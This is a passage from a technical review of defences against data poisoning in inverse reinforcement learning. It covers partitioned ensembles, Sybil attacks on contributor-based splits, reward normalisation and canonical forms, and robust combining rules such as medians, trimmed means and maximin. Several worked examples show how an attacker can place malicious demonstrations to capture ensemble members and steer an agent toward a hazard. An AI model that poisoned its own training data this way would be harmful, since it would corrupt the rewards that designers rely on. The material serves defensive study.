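Even a cleverer defence may be unable to avoid the conflict between large parts and a large attack budget. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to make an accurate prediction, then no defence can withstand more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ malicious examples in a dataset of $N$. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can remove examples as well as insert them.

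Suppose a task needs 20 demonstrations and the designer has 1,000, so $N/n$ is 50. Splitting the data into 50 parts of 20 withstands 24 malicious demonstrations, about half of $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, disjoint parts are close to the best possible defence, provided each member learns as efficiently as possible.

The paper offers proofs for three kinds of classification problem:

- matching each of a set of distinct inputs to its own label, when no two inputs share one
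- memorising labels that have nothing to do with each other
- classifying points that come from bell-shaped clouds with the same spread

For other problems, including IRL, it remains a conjecture. The paper also gives a more general argument, which compares two possible data distributions that call for different answers. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ clean examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing a share $\Delta$ of the examples on average.

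This argument doesn't depend on labels, so it also applies to independently collected demonstrations. Suppose two candidate reward functions would lead demonstrators to behave differently in only one run in 20, because the other runs never reach the relevant state. A learner then needs at least about 20 runs to tell which reward is right. An attacker who can rewrite 5% of the runs can hide the difference from any learner, including an ensemble.

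The general argument gives only a minimum for the number of clean examples needed, and noisy data can require far more. For example, reliably distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time takes several hundred tosses, so $N/n$ is well below 1% of the data. Yet if the dataset is large, a designer who calls the coin biased when more than 52.5% of the tosses are heads can withstand tampering with more than 2% of the tosses. Demonstrators are noisy too, so $N/n$ may understate what a good defence could achieve in IRL.

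Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that $n$ is usually unknown in practice and hard to determine. They also argue that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who can only insert examples and want to raise the overall error rate. In their experiments with undefended linear classifiers, 3% malicious data raised the error by less than four percentage points on some pairs of digits and by over 30 on a set of emails. They attribute much of the variation to how well separated the classes are and how extreme the inserted examples can be. The second factor resembles the limit $\varepsilon$ on how far malicious demonstrations may stray from the expert's.

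The conjecture suggests reducing the number of examples that each member needs. Wang and colleagues did this for images with better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. At similar accuracy, Deep Partition Aggregation could then withstand about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10, and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs. In IRL, a shorter list of well-chosen features could have a similar effect, because each member would have fewer weights to learn.

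Members can also share any information that the attacker can't corrupt. In Levine and Feizi's version for label attacks, every member trained on all the images without their labels, and only the labels were split. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, at least half the test images were still classified correctly after up to 392 labels were changed, and the ensemble's accuracy was 89%. Malicious demonstrations can contain misleading states as well as misleading actions, so sharing the recorded states would not be safe. The members can safely share a simulator or a feature list that the designer built without the contributors' help.

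### Members that resist a few bad examples

The requirement of $2k + 1$ parts assumes that one malicious example is enough to control a member's vote. EnsembleCert, the method introduced in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), instead calculates how many labels in each part an attacker would have to change to switch that member's vote to each alternative. It then finds the combination of switched votes that changes the ensemble's decision with the fewest label changes.

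Suppose five members learn from 20 demonstrations each, and it takes three malicious demonstrations to capture any one of them. An attacker has to capture three members, which takes nine malicious demonstrations. The ensemble therefore withstands up to eight, compared with only two under the simple count.

On CIFAR-10, an EnsembleCert ensemble withstood a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. With ten parts, the simple count could never guarantee more than five. On MNIST, the EnsembleCert medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In very small parts, a single changed label was often enough to alter a member's prediction, and there EnsembleCert gave the same guarantee as the simple count.

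These results depend on members that are hard to influence. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained the results with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. With weak regularisation, splitting the data into more parts improved the guarantee. The calculations cover only changed labels, and the main results are for a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks. A version for IRL would have to calculate the effect of adding whole runs.

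They also found that a single model trained on all the data could have a stronger guarantee than an ensemble of the same kind of model. The grid beside the cliff shows how this can happen. If the safe and straight routes are again the only ones possible, an agent that maximises the reward learned by MaxEnt IRL prefers to cross the cliff only if more than half of the demonstrations do. A single learner with 100 demonstrations therefore withstands 49 malicious ones. If the designer splits the data into ten parts of ten, an attacker can control six members with 36 malicious demonstrations, by placing six cliff crossings in each of six parts.

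This attack works only if the attacker can concentrate the malicious runs in chosen parts, so an unpredictable hash matters more when members are resistant.

### Contributors and false identities

If the designer splits the data by contributor, the same arithmetic applies to people instead of runs. In the earlier example, 50 people supply 20 runs each and any two of them may be hostile. Five parts are enough, with ten people and 200 runs in each. If the designer didn't group the runs by person, withstanding the same 40 hostile runs would take 81 parts of about 12 runs each. The hash function should use the contributor's identity, not the run's content, so that all of one person's runs go into the same part.

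Grouping has a drawback even when everyone is honest. Each member learns from only ten people, so each person's habits have more influence on its reward function. The members may then disagree more, which would let an attacker change the result of a vote by corrupting fewer of them.

The protection fails if one attacker can contribute under many names (a Sybil attack). Three accounts in different parts are enough to contaminate a majority of the five members. If the assignment is random and the attacker can't predict it, they need about four accounts on average to reach three different parts. Splitting by run into 81 parts doesn't solve the problem, because three accounts can supply 60 runs and 41 are enough to contaminate a majority.

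The budget must therefore cover the number of accounts an attacker could obtain, not the number of attackers. Identity checks or a charge for each account can limit how many an attacker obtains. Stolen accounts bypass both measures and come with a history of honest contributions.

Another option is to group the demonstrations by something harder to multiply than a name, such as the site or robot that recorded them, or by time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes Temporal Aggregation, which trains members on data from different periods and guarantees protection against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. If each part held one week of demonstrations, an attacker who was active for a single week could contaminate only one part, even with a thousand accounts. An attacker could still get round this by submitting a few runs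 every week.

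## Making the learned rewards comparable

After learning a reward function from each part, the designer has to combine them. Two members of the ensemble can rank every policy in the same order and still give very different numbers, because demonstrations do not fully determine a reward function. A consensus rule that uses the raw numbers can therefore choose a policy even when another policy scores higher under every member.

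### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\gamma = 1$ means no reduction. Members that agree about the best policy can still differ in these ways:

| Change | Formula | Effect on returns when $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
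| Scale | $R' = \lambda R$, with $\lambda > 0$ | Multiplies every return by $\lambda$ |
| Constant | $R' = R + c$ | Adds $cT$ to every return, if all runs have $T$ steps |
| Shaping | $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | Adds $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ |
| Redistribution | Any $R'$ with the same average over $s'$ for each $s$ and $a$ | Leaves every policy's expected return the same |

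Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only if all runs have the same length. In the grid beside the cliff, a run ends when the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step would change the reward per move from −1 to 1, so the agent would earn the most by never reaching the goal.

In the shaping formula, the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over a run, shaping adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so the potentials of all states between the start and the end cancel. The end potential must be the same for all runs and is usually set to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves the best policy, and that any change other than shaping and positive scaling may alter it without further assumptions about the environment.

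Redistribution matters only when an action has uncertain results. Suppose a move across ice succeeds half the time. A reward of 4 for success and 0 for slipping has the same average as a reward of 2 for either result.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward function cannot be ruled out even with unlimited data. If demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model and the learner knows how random they are, their demonstrations determine the reward's scale but do not rule out shaping or redistribution. Demonstrators who always act optimally reveal less, because their runs show which action is best but not by how much, and place almost no restriction on the rewards in unvisited states.

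The learner rarely knows how random the demonstrators are, so the scale of a member's fitted reward depends on how consistent its demonstrators were as well as on how bad the cliff is. In the earlier two-route calculation, nine safe runs out of ten gave the safe route a fitted advantage of 2.2 points, while six out of ten would give it only 0.4.

### How a consensus can go wrong without an attacker

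If the scale of the rewards is not limited, one member can dominate the mean. Suppose each of nine members gives the safe route 1 point more than the straight route, and the tenth gives the straight route 100 points more. The mean advantage of the safe route is $(9 - 100)/10 = -9.1$, so the agent takes the straight route across the cliff. The tenth member might be based on no better evidence than the others.

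The median limits the influence of one member whose rewards are much larger than the others', but adding different constants to the members' rewards can still distort it. Suppose three members' rewards all lie between −10 and 10, and someone then adds 0 to every reward of the first member, 100 to the second's and 200 to the third's. The median is now the second member's reward at every step, and the other two have no influence.

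Shaping causes a subtler problem. In the following hypothetical example, all three members are honest. An agent can reach its destination by a three-step path worth 0 in total or a direct path worth 0.5. The members agree on both totals but shape the three steps differently.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Three-step path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
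| Member B | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Member C | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Median at each step | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean at each step | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 | 0.5 |

The step-by-step median ranks the three-step path above the direct one, although every member ranks the direct path higher. The median uses member C's reward for the first step and member A's rewards for the other two, and these don't cancel. If the three steps formed a loop, the agent could gain a point per lap indefinitely, although each member assigns a lap a total reward of zero.

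The mean keeps the right order when the learned rewards differ by shaping or constants, because the average of several shaping terms is itself a shaping term, with the average potential. It canit fail when the rewards differ in scale. A step-by-step median limits the effect of one member's scale but can fail on constants and shaping. The designer therefore has to standardise the rewards before choosing between these rules based on their resistance to attack.

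### Shared features and normalised returns

The simplest remedy is to give every member the same features in the same units and cap the length of the weight vector. Scaled to length 1, the grid's true weights give the safe route an advantage of 38/14.2, or about 2.7 points. No member with weights of length 1 can score the straight route more than 4.5 points above the safe one, because 4.5 is the distance between the two routes' feature totals. If the clean members recover the true weights, the mean score over ten members is still higher for the safe route when three are contaminated.

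A cap limits large members but leaves small ones with less influence. Rescaling every weight vector to the same length equalises them, but it also amplifies weak evidence. A part with six cliff crossings out of ten gives the straight route an advantage of only 0.4 points before rescaling. After rescaling, that preference can count as much as one based on ten unanimous runs.

A short feature list also restricts shaping, because a member can add only the shaping terms its features can express. A constant may still be undetermined. When every run has the same number of moves, as in Alipanah's experiments, the demonstrations can't determine a weight on moves.

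Neural-network rewards have no fixed feature list, but the designer can restrict what they depend on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the learned function into a reward and a separate shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The reward $g$ depends only on the current state, and $h$ accounts for the shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and meets a further technical condition, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant. An ensemble could combine the members' $g$ functions and discard their $h$ functions. This doesn't work for tasks in which the reward depends on the action, such as when a robot is penalised for the energy it uses.

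A designer can instead normalise each member by its range of returns, the difference between the returns of its best and worst policies. This requires solving two planning problems per member. Dividing by the range removes differences of scale but leaves the shaping of individual steps in place. Normalising by the spread of the step rewards takes less computation but can go wrong when the members shape their rewards differently. In the three-member example, the standard deviation of the three step rewards is 0.8 for member A and 2.4 for member B. Dividing by these standard deviations would give the direct path a value of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, although its value was originally the same under both.

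In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned several reward functions from preferences, normalised each one separately and averaged them. They trained each member of the ensemble on a random resample of the comparisons, then trained new agents from scratch on the averaged reward. In a small two-room grid where the true reward was for staying in the inner room, a single learned reward sometimes produced agents that earned almost no true reward. With five members, every new agent did at least as well as the one that had helped to collect the data. They attribute the improvement to averaging, which reduced spuriously high rewards in the outer room, where the data was sparse. The experiment involved no attacker, so it shows that averaging can help when all members are trained on honest data, but not that the average is safe against malicious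 data.

### Canonical forms

A canonical form replaces every reward in a group of equivalent ones with the same representative. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one as part of a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison):

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

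Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the designer chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and centres the result. Raising the potential of a state changes the original reward and these averages by opposite amounts, so shaping cancels.

EPIC then measures the distance between two canonical rewards as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that, because correlation ignores scale and constants, this distance can be zero for rewards with different numerical values, as a comparison of equivalent rewards requires. To combine ensemble members instead of comparing them, the designer can divide each canonical reward by its length.

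Because EPIC draws the states independently, its averages include impossible transitions, such as a jump from the start straight to the goal. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. The problem is likely to be worse in an ensemble, because each member learns from so few demonstrations.

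Errors of this kind can spread to other transitions. Gleave and colleagues calculated how much changing one transition's reward alters the correction that the formula applies to others. With 20 states, four actions, uniform distributions and no discounting, a spurious reward of 1,000 on one transition shifts the canonical rewards of other transitions out of the same state by about 13 points. The member's ranking of policies doesn't change, but its rewards are no longer comparable with the other members', which is again a problem for a step-by-step median.

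Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances whose canonical forms also remove redistribution. Their simplest canonical form, Value-Adjusted Levelling, is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big].$$

$V(s)$ is the return that a fixed reference policy would earn from state $s$ under the member's reward, and the average is over the states that can follow the action. In the three-member example, if the reference policy takes the three-step path, $V$ under member A is 0 at the start, 0 after the first step and −1 after the second. The second step's reward therefore changes from 1 to $1 - 0 + (-1) = 0$. The same calculation turns all three steps into 0 for every member and leaves the direct path at 0.5, so the direct path now has the higher median reward.

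This form needs samples from the environment or a simulator, but it avoids impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured each distance's correlation with regret, the loss from pursuing one reward when the other is the true one. It was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for the dynamics-aware distance and 0.856 for Value-Adjusted Levelling.

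The distance estimate was less precise in a continuous task with a simulated robot arm. The distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should have been zero, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.7. Skalse and colleagues think sampling noise was the likely cause of the error, and the distances still ranked the rewards correctly. Noise of this size could make clean members of an ensemble appear to disagree.

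Distances can also show which members agree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version of STARC that is 0 when two rewards order policies the same way, 1 when they order them in opposite ways, and near 0.5 for almost all pairs. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards learned from different data, because a larger group is more likely to be right. That inference is weaker when there is an attacker, because contaminated members may resemble one another by reflecting the attacker's goal, while clean members trained on little data differ widely.

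A canonical form also preserves real disagreements between rewards. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that swaps B and C. An agent optimizing either reward goes to A when A is reachable, so both rewards can fit the same optimal demonstrations. If A becomes unreachable, the user's reward leads the agent to B and the learned reward leads it to C.

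### Choosing one reward from all that fit

The feasible set for a group of demonstrations contains every reward function consistent with them. Using the same rule to choose each ensemble member's reward from its own feasible set can fix scale, constants and shaping together.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the centroid, or average. The full feasible set is unbounded and has no average, so they restrict it to rewards that keep certain values within fixed limits. Their limits give every policy the demonstrators might follow equal weight, which a plain cap on each reward does not. The result depends on the assumed model of the demonstrators. For optimal demonstrators with one action per state, it is

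$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{for other actions in a visited state.} \end{cases}$$

For maximum-entropy demonstrators, the centroid is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the model is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

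These rewards are easy to compare, but they mostly encourage the agent to replay the demonstrated actions. In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli moved the agent to a grid in which the arrow actions worked backwards, and its policy still mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions. A designer who chose IRL so that the agent could plan beyond the demonstrations would lose part of that advantage. If the scores are 1 and 0 and an odd number of members have all visited a state, the median is a majority vote on the demonstrated action.

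In the version for optimal demonstrators, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives a score of 1 to any action that appears even once in a visited state, so one malicious run in a part of ten can make stepping towards the cliff score as high as the move made in the other nine. In the logarithmic version, the score depends on how often the action is taken. An action taken in nine runs out of ten scores −0.1, and one taken in a single run scores −2.3. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the algorithm sets a minimum probability, which also limits how low a score can go.

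Unvisited states need a default score, and the default affects the consensus. With four possible actions, the algorithm for optimal demonstrators gives each action in an unvisited state a score of 0.25. Suppose two of five clean members have visited a state and agree on the action, while the other three have not visited it. The median score is 0.25 for every action, so the only evidence about the state has no effect on the median. The mean gives the demonstrated action 0.55 and each of the others 0.15.

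Kim and colleagues instead require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one over all states and actions, which fixes the scale. This constraint still permits an uninformative constant reward, so they choose the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a deliberately poor baseline policy, such as one that acts at random. More than one reward may achieve this maximum. Because the score is linear, optimising it usually leads to a corner of the feasible set, so small differences between clean members' demonstrations could produce quite different rewards.

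### Scoring whole trajectories

The designer could combine scores for whole trajectories, because shaping cancels when the trajectories start in the same state and have the same end potential. If they also have the same length, constants added to the reward don't matter either. In the three-member example, the median total is 0 for the three-step path and 0.5 for the direct one, which gives the right answer without a canonical form.

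The learned rewards can still differ in scale. Replacing the scores with ranks removes that difference but also discards how much better one run is than another. An agent that has to weigh a 10% risk of falling off the cliff against saving two moves needs that information.

There are also too many trajectories to score them all. With four actions, a ten-step run has about a million possible action sequences, and a 50-step run has about $10^{30}$. A learner could sample some of them, but Fu and colleagues found that adversarial IRL learned very poorly from entire trajectories because the estimates varied too much. It is more practical to have the members score a short list of candidate routes or policies.

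### What a contaminated member can still do

The remedies cover different changes, and some work only under further conditions.

| Remedy | Scale | Constant | Shaping | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features, capped weights | Limited | Only if the features exclude it | Only if the features exclude it | Needs a suitable feature list |
| Returns normalised by their range | Removed | Removable if runs have equal length | Remains in the steps | Two planning problems per member |
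| EPIC canonical form, then normalisation | Removed | Removed | Removed | Relies on rewards for impossible transitions |
| Value-Adjusted Levelling, then normalisation | Removed | Removed with discounting or equal-length runs | Removed | Needs samples from the environment |
| Reward centroid | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly replays demonstrated actions |
| Whole-trajectory scores | Remains | Cancels if lengths match | Cancels if start and end potentials match | Too many trajectories |

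The designer should choose the reference policy, the sampling distributions and the units of the features without using the pooled demonstrations. For example, if each member divided a speed feature by the average speed in the whole dataset, a few malicious runs at extreme speeds would change every member's reward, and splitting the data would no longer confine the attack.

Even after careful standardisation, an attacker who controls what a member learns can concentrate that member's influence on one choice. Suppose normalisation gives every reward function a length of 1, and a clean member spreads its rewards evenly over 25 transitions, with 0.2 on each. A contaminated member can put −1 on a single transition and 0 on the rest. In an ensemble of ten, one such member reduces the mean for that transition to 0.08. Two that target the same transition reduce it to −0.04, although the other eight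 members score it at 0.2.

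## Choosing the rule that combines the rewards

Once the members' rewards are on a comparable scale, the designer needs a consensus rule to combine them. Rules differ in how much damage they let a contaminated member do. One measure is the breakdown point, which *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) describes as the smallest fraction of a sample that an attacker must corrupt to change the result arbitrarily. Here the sample is the set of ensemble members, not the demonstrations.

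### Combining a single weight

Suppose each of five members has learned a weight on avoiding a hazard, where a positive weight rewards the agent for staying away. The four clean members have weights of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, and the contaminated member has a weight of −5.

The simplest rule is the mean,

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of members. It comes to −0.37, so the combined reward encourages the agent to enter the hazard. The attacker could produce any other result just as easily. For example, a weight of −8.15 would make the mean exactly −1. One bad value is enough to ruin the mean, so its breakdown point is $1/m$, which *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* notes is the lowest possible.

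If the designer caps every weight at 1 in size, the contaminated member can report no less than −1, and the mean is 0.43. No attack can push a capped mean beyond the cap, so the breakdown point is no longer informative. A more useful measure is the share of members an attacker must contaminate to reverse the mean's sign. If the clean members' average weight is $c$ and the contaminated ones all report −1, the mean stays positive as long as the contaminated share is below $c/(1+c)$. With the clean weights above, $c$ is about 0.79 and the limit is 44%, almost as good as a majority vote. If the clean members were only mildly against the hazard, with an average weight of 0.1, the limit would be 9%.

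The trimmed mean sorts the weights, discards the $b$ lowest and the $b$ highest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{m-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{m-b} w_{(i)},$$

where $w_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest weight. With $b = 1$, the rule drops −5 and 0.9 and gives 0.75. Its breakdown point is $(b+1)/m$, because the attacker needs one more member than the rule discards from each end.

The median is the middle value, which is also 0.75 here. The attacker must corrupt three of the five members to move it without limit, and in a large ensemble the breakdown point is about one half. Making the malicious weight more extreme has no effect, because the median depends only on which side of the middle that weight falls on.

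With two contaminated members at −5 and three clean ones at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.7. The attacker has pushed it to the edge of the clean members' range but no further. At least three of the five weights must be at or below the median, and at least three must be at or above it. Only two members are contaminated, so each of these groups includes at least one clean weight, which keeps the median within the clean members' range.

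| Rule | Contaminated members needed to move it without limit | Result with one at −5 | Result with two at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 of 5 | −0.37 | −1.52 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | 2 of 5 | 0.75 | −1.17 |
| Median | 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

In a larger ensemble, the trimmed mean can use more of the honest evidence than the median. If there are 20 members and up to four of them may be contaminated, the trimmed mean can discard the four lowest and four highest weights and average the middle 12, which should reduce random error more than the median, which uses only the middle two. However, a fifth contaminated member can move the trimmed mean without limit, while the median can withstand nine.

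The median's guarantee held in a robotics experiment. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) combines a robot policy's overlapping predictions of the action to take at each time step, some of them corrupted. Where the guarantee applied, the median stayed within the range of the clean predictions in all 53,704 time steps that included a corrupted one, while the mean left that range in 81% to 93% of them. In a comparison of rules, weighted averages completed the task 60% of the time, and rules based on ranking the predictions raised the success rate by at least 28 percentage points. The median raised the success rate by 24 points even in a condition with too many corrupted predictions for the guarantee to hold. The predictions were actions, not rewards, so the experiment tests the combining rule but not whether reward learning produces clean members that agree.

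Keeping the median within the range of the clean weights helps only if every weight in that range is acceptable. If the clean weights were −0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, two contaminated members could pull the median down to −0.1, and the agent would again seek out the hazard.

The median can also be wrong without an attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) studies training spread over several machines and gives an example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A median-based rule estimates the median, not the mean, however many honest machines take part. In IRL, a similar bias could arise if most ensemble members learn a small penalty for a hazard and a few learn a very large one because their demonstrations contain more evidence about it.

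### Combining many weights

A reward function usually has more than one weight. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each separately:

$$\hat w_j = \operatorname{med}(w_{1,j}, \ldots, w_{m,j}) \quad \text{for each feature } j.$$

A designer can apply the same rule to a table of rewards, with one coordinate for each state and action. A minority of contaminated members can't push any coordinate outside the range of the clean members' values, but differences in shaping between members can distort the total rewards.

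However, they can push every coordinate to the edge of its range at once. If each of 100 weights moves by 0.1, the weight vector moves a distance of 1. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) derives an error bound for this rule that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates.

The geometric median treats each member's weights as a single point and chooses the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

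$$\hat w = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert z - w_i \rVert_2.$$

When each reward function has only one weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a tug-of-war in which every participant pulls with the same force, regardless of distance. A contaminated member at a distance of 5,000 therefore pulls no harder than one at a distance of 5. *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) gives the breakdown point as one half, which means that contaminated members can't move the result arbitrarily far if they make up less than half of the ensemble.

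Balancing these pulls shows how far an attacker can get below that limit. If all the clean members lie within a distance $r$ of some centre and a share $\alpha$ of the ensemble is contaminated, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\, r$$

of that centre. The factor is 1.03 with one contaminated member in five and 1.34 with two in five. It does not depend on the number of features.

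This limit on the total distance doesn't protect each weight separately. Suppose three clean members agree on a weight of 0.8 for avoiding the hazard, but have weights of −1, 0 and 1 on speed. Two contaminated members put 0 on speed and −5 on avoiding the hazard. The coordinate-wise median keeps the hazard weight at 0.8, while the geometric median lowers it to 0.22. If the clean members' speed weights were −2, 0 and 2, the geometric median would lower the hazard weight to −0.35, and the agent would seek out the hazard. Two of the clean members would pull mostly along the speed axis, so they would do little to resist the attacker's pull on the hazard weight.

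El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a skewed geometric median, which rescales the axes, finds the median, and then reverses the rescaling. In this example, halving the speed axis would bring the hazard weight back up to 0.22. But the designer would have to know in advance which features the honest members are likely to disagree about.

The coordinate-wise median is the better choice when a few features obviously matter for safety and the designer can define them separately. The geometric median makes more sense when there are many features and none means much alone.

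### The worst case

A more cautious designer could judge each policy by its lowest score from any member:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi),$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under member $i$'s reward. This is called a maximin rule.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, apply the same idea to every reward function that is consistent with an expert's behaviour. As in Kim and colleagues' method, a weight vector $w$ is consistent if the expert falls short of optimal by at most a set amount, $\epsilon$:

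$$w^\top \mu_E \ge w^\top \mu - \epsilon \quad \text{for every achievable } \mu,$$

where $\mu$ holds the feature expectations of any other policy. The agent then maximises its lowest return over all consistent weights.

In their example, the top route through a grid is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert takes the top route, which is consistent with both reward functions when $\epsilon = 25$. A learner that has to do at least as well as the expert under each reward function would also take the top route. The maximin agent takes the bottom route because its worst-case value is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

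Under this rule, an agent tends to avoid anything the expert never encountered. Huang and colleagues used an expert policy from a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, then placed the agent in a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth type. The agent avoided the new terrain completely and favoured the same familiar types as the expert. A comparison agent that received a random reward for the new terrain did cross it.

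In a second experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart near two unfamiliar blocks. One expert's policy showed that the first block was worth avoiding, and the agent stayed away from both. When Huang and colleagues added a second expert who travelled towards the other block, the agent also travelled towards it. Each extra expert rules out some reward functions, so a malicious expert could lead the agent to treat a dangerous block as safe.

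In an ensemble, each extra member instead adds a reward function that the policy has to satisfy, so one contaminated member can rule out good outcomes by scoring them very low. Suppose four clean members agree on the scores below and the designer has limited all scores to between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Each clean member | Contaminated member | Lowest score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe route | 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
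| Stand still | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cross the cliff | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The attacker vetoes both harmless policies, so the maximin agent crosses the cliff. Adding more clean members wouldn't help, because the lowest score would stay the same. With no cap, the breakdown point is $1/m$, the same as for the mean.

A designer who wants to tolerate up to $k$ contaminated members can keep some of the minimum's caution by using the $(k+1)$th lowest score. With $k = 1$, the second-lowest scores in the table are 0.9, 0 and −0.8, so the agent takes the safe route. As long as the clean members outnumber the contaminated ones, this score lies between the lowest and highest clean scores. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* shows the general trade-off, in which the breakdown point falls from one half at the median towards zero at the extreme quantiles.

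Other versions of the worst-case rule address uncertainty rather than sabotage. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* balances average performance against risk over many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. A single extreme member can shift both the mean and the worst case, so blending them wouldn't by itself protect an ensemble. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over models that each leave out part of the preference data. If each of ten models left out a different tenth, nine of them would still train on any given malicious example.

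The worst-case rule may also bring little benefit when there is no attacker. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared six rules, including the mean and the minimum, for combining five judges' scores over 120 test prompts. No rule selected detectably better responses than the mean. The comparison did not include a median or a contaminated judge.

### Majority votes and their limits

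The designer can also ignore the size of the scores and ask which of two policies more members prefer. Policy A beats policy B if

$$\#\{i : J_i(A) > J_i(B)\} > \frac{m}{2}.$$

When the members vote, their rewards don't have to share a scale. Voting has no breakdown point in the usual sense, because it produces a choice rather than a number. A contaminated member can switch one vote, which changes the margin by two. If ten members vote eight to two, an attacker needs to contaminate three of the majority to produce a tie and four to reverse the result.

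The trouble starts with three or more options. Suppose three members rank three routes as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An agent that kept switching to whichever route beat its current one would never settle. The designer needs a further rule to break the cycle, and an attacker who knows that rule can plan the attack with it in mind. A contaminated member 3 might have caused the cycle, since members 1 and 2 both prefer B to C and would not produce a cycle alone. An attacker can't leave the vote without a winner when a majority of all members are clean and share a first choice, because that choice beats every alternative.

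Medians can also produce a choice that looks odd. Suppose three members give four options these rewards:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

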